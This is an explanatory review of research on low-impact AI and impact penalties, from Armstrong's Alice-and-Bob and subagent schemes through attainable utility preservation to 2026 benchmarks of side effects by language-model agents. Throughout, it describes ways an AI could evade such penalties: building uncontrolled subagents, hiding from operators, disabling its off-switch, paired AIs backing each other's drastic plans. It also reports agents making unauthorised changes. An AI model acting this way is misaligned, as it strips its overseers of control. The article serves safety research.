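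The success must not be too unlikely without the AI. Armstrong suggests a chance of at least about 1 in 10,000, because odd things start to happen among rarer events. He also warns against very ambitious goals, because their large effects give the AI more room to hide others.

Commenters pointed out that lucky advice can still be harmful. An adviser might make the owners rich by setting off a market crash or a civil war from which they profit, and such cases could be common among the emulation's rare successes. The list of stocks avoids most of this problem. One stock does best in any year, good or bad, and the random device is equally likely to have chosen it either way. As long as the recommendation does not move the market, conditioning on A does not make crashes more common in the baseline. But the AI can then communicate only one choice out of a thousand, or just under ten bits.

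Christiano thought there was a more direct way to achieve the same aim. In his version, the operators leave the AI off 1 per cent of the time, and another 1 per cent of the time they run it and shred its answer. The AI loses points if a hypothetical observer could tell these cases apart, which discourages side effects. In a further 2 per cent of cases, an evaluator receives either the AI's answer or a human's, and the AI loses points if the evaluator can tell which. The rest of the time, the operators use the answer. This version needs neither a human in a box nor a list of choices. But the AI has to match human answers, so to get answers better than a human's, the operators would still need something like Armstrong's allowance for success.

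### Alice and Bob

A random device cannot provide a baseline for a task at which it would almost never succeed. For such cases, Armstrong and Levinstein divide the work between two AIs, Alice and Bob. In their example, a laser can deflect an approaching asteroid. Event X switches on Alice, who supplies the laser's x-coordinate, and event Y switches on Bob, who supplies the y-coordinate. Each AI cares only about worlds in which the other is off.

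Suppose the asteroid has a 90 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. If Bob is off, the laser has no correct y-coordinate and will miss, so the chance remains 90 per cent whether or not Alice gives the correct x-coordinate. She therefore counts her answer as low impact and gives it, since her goal function rewards it. Bob gives the y-coordinate for the same reason. Both are in fact on, and the laser deflects the asteroid. Alice would expect escaping and taking over the world to have a large impact even with Bob off, so the penalty still deters her from doing so.

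Alice does not have to believe anything false. In *Utility vs Probability*, Armstrong shows that changing an agent's utilities can have the same effect on its behaviour as changing its probabilities. Alice's expected gain from choosing one plan over another is

P(Y) × (gain if Bob is on) + P(¬Y) × (gain if Bob is off)

If the designers multiply her utility by zero in every world where Bob is on, the first term disappears. She may be 99.9 per cent sure that he is on, but only the 0.1 per cent chance that he is off affects her choice. *False Thermodynamic Miracles* describes a related trick, in which an AI acts as though random molecular motion had overwritten a signal, when in fact the signal went through.

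This works only if Alice cannot influence whether Bob is on. If worlds with Bob on are worth nothing to her and she expects a positive score with him off, she has a reason to switch him off. Armstrong's solution is utility indifference, which makes the two cases equally valuable to her.

When Armstrong (2017) posted a link to the paper, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy commented that she doubted it was safe to ask for the correct x-coordinate. If the designers have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can use a safe program that only does mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, it may find an unintended way to influence the world through the coordinate.

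The scheme also fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can meet. Once Alice sees Bob moving, only the tiny chance that he is off despite appearances matters to her. She then has to act on some complicated explanation of what she sees, and Armstrong and Levinstein consider her behaviour at that point undefined.

### Subagents and artificial concepts

To let the robots meet, Armstrong and Levinstein consider having Alice design a subagent that follows general concepts, such as not taking over the world. Alice would choose concepts that keep the subagent harmless if Bob is off, and the designers would hope that the same concepts keep it harmless if he is on. But she could equally well choose the concept "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if he is on", because a subagent that followed it would be safe in every world she cares about.

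*The president didn't die* shows how hard it is to extend good behaviour in this way. Armstrong imagines an AI that behaves well if the American president dies on 1 April, and asks how to make it also behave well if the president lives. In his scenario, the vice-president would start a nuclear war as president. An AI with the rule "launch a coup if the vice-president becomes president" prevents the war and otherwise does nothing. The rule "launch a coup on 2 April" works just as well if the president has died, but is disastrous if he is alive.

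Making the AI believe that the president is dead, whatever the evidence, does not help, because it has to imagine a larger and larger conspiracy and may end up rejecting the laws of physics. Dewey suggested an AI that learns normally but, before each decision, replaces only the fact of whether the president is alive. If the president's death would have led to a nuclear war, this AI would see an army barracks in an undamaged Paris and start digging for its remains in imaginary rubble. The designers could instead forbid the AI to base its decisions on whether the president is alive, but it might then decide to build another AI that checks.

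The difficulty resembles the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle. A thing is grue if it is green before a certain future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we cannot tell from these observations which concept to extend into the future. "Grue" seems artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to separate such concepts from natural ones.

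Armstrong tried to find one in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*. For a concept Z and possible evidence E, he takes the logarithm of

P(Y∧Z|E) × P(¬Y∧¬Z|E) / (P(Y∧¬Z|E) × P(¬Y∧Z|E))

which measures how closely Z is connected with Bob's being on (∧ means "and"). For a natural concept, this should vary little with the evidence. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war does not depend on Bob. If Z is simply "nuclear war", the fraction is always 1. If Z is "war if Bob is on, peace if he is off", it is about 1/9,800 when war has a probability of 1 per cent, and about 9,800 when news reports raise that to 99 per cent. The artificial concept gives itself away by this huge swing.

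Armstrong also bars concepts whose probability changes by more than a factor of 100 depending on whether Bob is on. This keeps the subagent from reacting to the sight of another robot, which would be extremely unlikely if Bob were off. The laser is supposed to reduce the chance of a collision by a factor of only about 10, so the concept "the asteroid hits the Earth" is still permitted.

A commenter asked whether the subagent could build a further subagent whose code does something drastic only if Bob is on, since the statement "a machine with this code exists" does not mention Bob. Armstrong answered that his test would still exclude that statement, because a later nuclear war would be evidence for it only if Bob was on. The commenter replied that the test would then exclude the task itself, because a deflected asteroid is evidence for "the laser has the correct y-coordinate" only if the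 other AI supplied its coordinate too.

Armstrong agreed. He returned to the factor of 100, but then realised that it would be unsafe to let an AI make a nuclear war 100 times more likely. He proposed a limit of 2 instead, with an exemption for an announcement that the asteroid had missed, and conceded in the same discussion that the scheme might have a "fatal flaw". The objection looks damaging because the operators want Alice and Bob to have a large effect only when both are on, and the dangerous subagent works the same way.

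### AIs that are harmless only one at a time

Several low impact AIs may together have a large impact, even without a deliberate scheme. Suppose two AIs have the same drastic plan, and each will carry it out if the other fails. Each compares the future with a baseline in which it is off. In that baseline the other AI carries out the plan, so each concludes that its own actions make no difference. A single AI could create the same situation by building its own backup.

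Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce. Each of the two AIs then acts as if it were alone, expects the plan to have a large effect, and rejects it. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a patch for one problem, and warn that people stop patching a design when they run out of objections, even if it is still unsafe.

The patch also has the opposite weakness, since it makes every AI judge its effects as Alice and Bob do:

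| | Penalty if the AI counts the other as on | Penalty if the AI counts the other as off |
|---|---|---|
| Either AI can cause the effect alone | Low | High |
| The effect requires both AIs | High | Low |

The patch catches plans that either AI could carry out alone, but misses harm that requires both AIs. Designers could make each AI pass both tests, but Alice and Bob would then refuse to give their coordinates, and the asteroid would hit the Earth.

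## Later research on impact measures, 2016 to 2026

Armstrong's output channel exempts the consequences of a single message. An article on the website Arbital discusses more broadly which consequences a low-impact AI should be free to cause. Naiff and Goel date the article to 2018 and don't name its author. The writer considered Armstrong's suggestions "mostly shot down" but still counted them as progress.

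Suppose someone tells an AI to paint all cars pink. People should be able to notice the new colour and enjoy the benefit they wanted from it. If the AI counts these reactions as impact, it has a reason to prevent them, perhaps by obscuring people's vision. Similarly, an AI that cures cancer might kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. The designers could exempt everything that follows from the finished task. But if the AI uses paint made of self-replicating nanomachines, the exemption also covers whatever the nanomachines consume after the cars are pink.

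People can tell these consequences apart because they welcome one and not the other. But an AI that has to know what people welcome no longer has the simple goal that made low impact attractive. The designers could instead exempt from the penalty whatever follows from most ways of doing the task, since people would notice almost any pink paint but few paints replicate. This rule gives the wrong answer for an AI that shuts down a nuclear power station, because the operators want as little radiation as possible, not a typical amount. As a fallback, the designers could list the few consequences they want, such as healthier patients and a larger population, and penalise the rest. They could also use the impact measure to find a plan's largest effects and ask the operators about those.

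### From the state of the world to the agent's options

Armstrong's measures compare two worlds. In 2018, researchers began to measure how an agent's actions change what it can still do. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) at the AI company DeepMind compare two irreversible changes, breaking eggs and breaking a vase. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, but it can cross a room without breaking a vase. Because a ban on irreversible changes would rule out both, they subtract a weighted penalty from the task reward, as Armstrong does. With a suitable weight, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the reward for crossing the room a few seconds faster, but the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for the omelette. Useful effects then need no exemption, as long as their reward exceeds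 their penalty.

Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of its small world. The reachability of a state is γ<sup>N</sup>, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there and γ is a number such as 0.99. A state ten steps away scores about 0.90, and one that the agent can never reach scores 0. With n possible states, the penalty is

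(1/n) × Σ max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0)

The "max" means that gains in reachability do not count.

In one experiment, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses a point with each move. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't move it again. A slightly longer path pushes the box sideways, so that the agent can still move it. Neither path lets the agent restore the exact starting arrangement, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the starting arrangement, is therefore equally high for both paths, and agents with that penalty took the shortest one. Relative reachability gives a higher penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because doing so rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else. Agents with this penalty took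 the longer path and still reached the goal, with nearly the best possible performance over 20 runs.

However, Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 and keeping the one with the best score. That score included safety, and the agent could not see it. The experiment therefore shows that a good weight exists in this environment, but operators who could not already recognise the safe outcome might not find that weight.

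Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of side goals that it does not have to pursue. For each side goal, Q is the total reward the agent could still collect if it took a certain action and then did its best at that goal, with later rewards counting slightly less. The penalty for an action is

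Σ |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)| / Σ Q(doing nothing)

Here is an invented example with two side goals:

| Action | Q for goal 1 | Q for goal 2 | Total change | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Break a vase | 10 | 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3/15 = 0.2 |
| Gain power | 18 | 9 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 12/15 = 0.8 |

Gaining power has the larger penalty even though it helps with both side goals. Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses because an agent cannot collect reward after its operators switch it off. Hiding from the operators would raise every Q-value compared with being off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

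The side goals do not have to include anything people want. Turner and colleagues expected most goals to depend on many of the same things, so that preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals would also preserve the ability to pursue the right one. They tested this in five small grid worlds with 30 random side goals and λ = 0.67. In four worlds, the agent could do its task harmlessly, for example by reaching a goal without bumping into a person. In the fifth, it could reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch. The full version of AUP did the four tasks without harm and let itself be shut down in the fifth. An agent without a penalty failed in three worlds, and one with an early form of relative reachability failed in two. A simpler version of AUP worked with as few as five random side goals.

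In the worlds with a goal square, reaching it ends the run, so the agent can no longer pursue any side goal. The Q-values for those goals all fall to zero, the penalty is 1, and finishing scores 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. At λ = 0.67 the score is 0.33, but above λ = 1 the agent never finishes. Even here, the agent does useful work only because the designers chose a weight low enough to allow the impact of finishing.

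AUP improves on the February 2013 formula, under which a newspaper report about the AI could count as much as a conquest. Under AUP, a report counts only if it changes what the agent can do. Alexander Turner, who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, had argued in 2018 that painting cars pink has a low impact, but filling the universe with pink cars has a high one because little else is possible afterwards. This approach is a promising answer to the problem of replicating paint because it doesn't require a list of permitted consequences.

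### From "never switched on" to "does nothing now"

Krakovna and colleagues tested a baseline like Armstrong's, in which the agent does nothing from the start, with a vase on a conveyor belt. Left alone, the vase falls off the end and breaks. The agent gets 50 points for taking it off the belt, but then receives a penalty at every step because the vase is intact and would have broken under the baseline. With several of the penalties they tested, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, undoing the useful work it had been rewarded for.

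Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent then receives only one penalty for rescuing the vase, at the same time as the reward, and the next baseline includes the rescued vase. With this baseline, none of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested led the agent to put the vase back.

The newer baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the operators will switch an agent off in two steps unless it disables the switch, and its only side goal is to stay on. With a discount factor γ of 0.996, disabling the switch at once has a Q-value of 250. Doing nothing for one step has a Q-value of 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The measured change is only 1, but it would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with actually being shut down. To correct this, Turner and colleagues had the agent project both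 choices several steps ahead, assuming it took no further action. A version without this projection disabled the switch.

Doing nothing may also be a disastrous baseline. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee inside spills, so an AI driver would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "follow the road" as a better default, but find it hard to define such defaults without referring to the task. Naiff and Goel add that an agent should sometimes reverse its own effects. A robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it afterward, but under the newer baseline the open door soon counts as normal.

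### How much impact to allow

In February 2020, Turner proposed a way to choose the strength of the penalty. He divides a plan's impact by an allowance, so an allowance of 2 is the same as λ = 0.5. The operators raise the allowance from a very small value, which is the same as gradually lowering λ. To avoid skipping the safe range, they first estimate four numbers: the smallest impact of any catastrophe, the largest impact of any reasonable plan, and the highest and lowest task scores among reasonable plans. (They can ignore a plan if another scores higher without having more impact.) If task scores run from 0 to 1, the safety margin is at least

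(catastrophe's impact / reasonable plan's impact) × (highest score − lowest score)

A catastrophe scores at most 1 on the task, so it cannot beat doing nothing until the allowance reaches the catastrophe's impact. A reasonable plan becomes the best choice by the time the allowance reaches the plan's impact divided by the difference in scores. The margin is the first allowance divided by the second. In Turner's example, catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of reasonable plans and the scores differ by 0.3, so the margin is at least 3. The operators could then double the allowance at each step without missing the safe range.

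The invented figures for the February 2013 design show when this works. The unseen paperclip had an impact of 0.02 and the takeover an impact of 2. If making the paperclip scores 0.99 and doing nothing scores 0, the margin is 100 × 0.99 = 99. The useful plan that would almost certainly be noticed had an impact of 1.98, so its margin is only about 1.01 × 0.99 = 1, and the rule guarantees no safe range. Turner assumes that the impact measure gives catastrophes a much higher impact than reasonable plans, but the 2013 measure did not do this for useful work. The starting allowance must also be safe. Turner suggests starting with the impact of making one paperclip and raising the allowance by that amount each time.

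### Subagents

AUP discourages an agent from gaining power for itself. In early 2020, Armstrong examined whether the agent could get round this by building a subagent. As Naiff and Goel summarise his findings, a subagent does not help the agent evade a penalty for losing abilities, but it can help the agent evade one for gaining them. It does this by building a subagent more powerful than itself and giving up control of it, so the agent's own abilities do not increase.

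A commenter under Turner's 2018 post had described a similar case. An agent must keep its ability to pursue goal A and gain no ability to affect goal B. It builds a powerful subagent that pursues the agent's real goal but would switch to goal A if asked. With the figures in the table above, the two side goals could stay at 10 and 5, for a penalty of 0, while the subagent takes over. Turner had expected that creating a powerful successor would count as nearly the same impact as being one. Armstrong's result undermines that expectation for successors the agent does not control. The agent might also persuade a person to act for it.

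Relative reachability does not penalise gains in power, and Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful enough agent could do drastic things while keeping its options open. Armstrong's older measures, which compare worlds, do not have this weakness, because they count a subagent's effects like any others. Measuring options makes it easier to permit ordinary useful work, but harder to detect harm that leaves the agent's own options unchanged.

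### Doubts about the programme

Another commenter under the 2018 post doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful. Suppose people are familiar with the action that sets the agent's impact limit, but any other action makes them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. Shutdown affects almost every side goal, so the agent might be unable to take any of those other actions. People's reactions could therefore make useful work impossible, as the effect of being noticed did in the February 2013 design.

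The commenter also thought it hard for a measure to be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophe, and still let the agent do some useful work. Turner had published a list of properties that a good measure should have. A constant penalty of 1.01, just above the limit, would have all but one of them, but the agent would never do anything.

Krakovna worried that penalising gains in ability could "cripple" an agent. A button that stops the agent might be a supervisor's signal, which it should leave alone, or an obstacle, which it should remove. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) discourages the agent from disabling the button in either case.

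Other critics questioned whether even a working measure would help much. Oliver Habryka, who recommended a grant for Turner in 2019, still considered impact measures very unlikely to produce much progress on the core problems of AI alignment. Turner asked why people were so pessimistic and listed several possible reasons himself. For example, competition might lead developers to weaken or drop the penalty, and a single developer who did so could cause a disaster.

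Christiano doubted that low-impact AI would suit the work people will need done. He expected them to want help with negotiating agreements, improving institutions and building safer AI while the world changes faster and faster. He thought the most likely failure was that people would gradually lose their ability to steer events, not that an AI meant to have a small impact would suddenly have a large one. Low impact made more sense to him if people had already decided against rapid change and wanted to avoid causing it by accident.

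Turner later wrote that his 2018 post had not communicated its main ideas well. In a review of the post, he argued that an agent has a reason to harm people mainly because harming them makes it more able to achieve its own goal, so he proposed penalising it for becoming more able to do so. Such a penalty requires no knowledge of human values, and an agent might still do useful work with the power it already has. But the proposal does not answer Christiano, whose examples of useful work require a great deal of influence.

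Another reviewer thought AUP was more progress than had seemed possible at the time. Interest has nevertheless declined. LessWrong lists about forty posts from 2018 to 2020 under the tag *Impact Regularization*, but only nine from 2023 to mid-2026.

### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent research on side effects mostly concerns language models that use tools to do office work or write software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of permitted changes, and any other change counted as a side effect. For instance, an agent asked to answer a customer's email about an outage might also comment on an internal ticket about it. The models achieved the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs, but 12.8 per cent of those successful runs included an unauthorised change.

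Two models with almost the same success rate differed greatly in their side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal in 87.6 per cent of runs and made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent, while GPT-5.4 achieved it in 88.1 per cent and made unauthorised changes in 7.5 per cent. An agent can therefore avoid many side effects without doing less work, at least when people can list the changes it may make. Such lists are a practical form of the Arbital article's fallback, but they do not show how to handle tasks whose acceptable consequences nobody can list.

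Side effects can be far more common in programming. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for unintended harm, coding agents completed over 95.1 per cent of tasks on average but achieved only 37.0 per cent "safe success". *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that agents often harmed outsiders while helping each other, even though a safe way to help was always available.

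Training can reduce specific kinds of harm. *RLVP* (2026) rewarded agents for finishing tasks and penalised them for breaking rules such as "read before you change anything". Violations fell almost to zero while task success stayed high. These penalties cover only rules the designers thought of, whereas an impact measure is meant to cover harms they did not foresee.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks five aims by importance: deferring to people, preserving the off-switch, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. He weights them so that no task reward can make up for a significant impact penalty. The low-impact aim is a version of AUP for agents that are uncertain about the state of the world. Nayebi proves that, in a one-step model, the best policy is to wait for human approval, preserve the switch and be truthful. He also proves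 that the expected benefit of the task is not negative, provided that people switch the agent off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

An agent that achieved nothing could also satisfy this guarantee, since a benefit of zero is not negative. Over many steps, the guarantee holds only if even the worst safe course of events produces at least as much total task benefit as the largest possible benefit from a single step. The proof therefore assumes much of the usefulness that Armstrong was trying to obtain.

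Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested a penalty inspired by AUP, with other scores in place of attainable utility. Weaker language models score each of a stronger model's possible actions, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious action. The weight rises after a violation and falls after a safe step, so nobody has to choose the right value in advance. In a text adventure game with moral choices, ten runs of 100 steps gave these averages:

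| Policy | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Penalty, target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Penalty, target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Penalty, target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With the 15 per cent target, the agent committed about two fifths fewer violations than without a penalty and earned about the same reward. Stricter targets reduced the reward, but it stayed above the always-cautious policy's. However, the penalty relies on the weaker models' judgements of matters such as honesty, fairness and harm, so it is not value-neutral. The weight also rises only after someone detects a violation. Overman and Bayati accept that this makes the method poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and an AI takeover would leave no chance to raise the weight afterwards.
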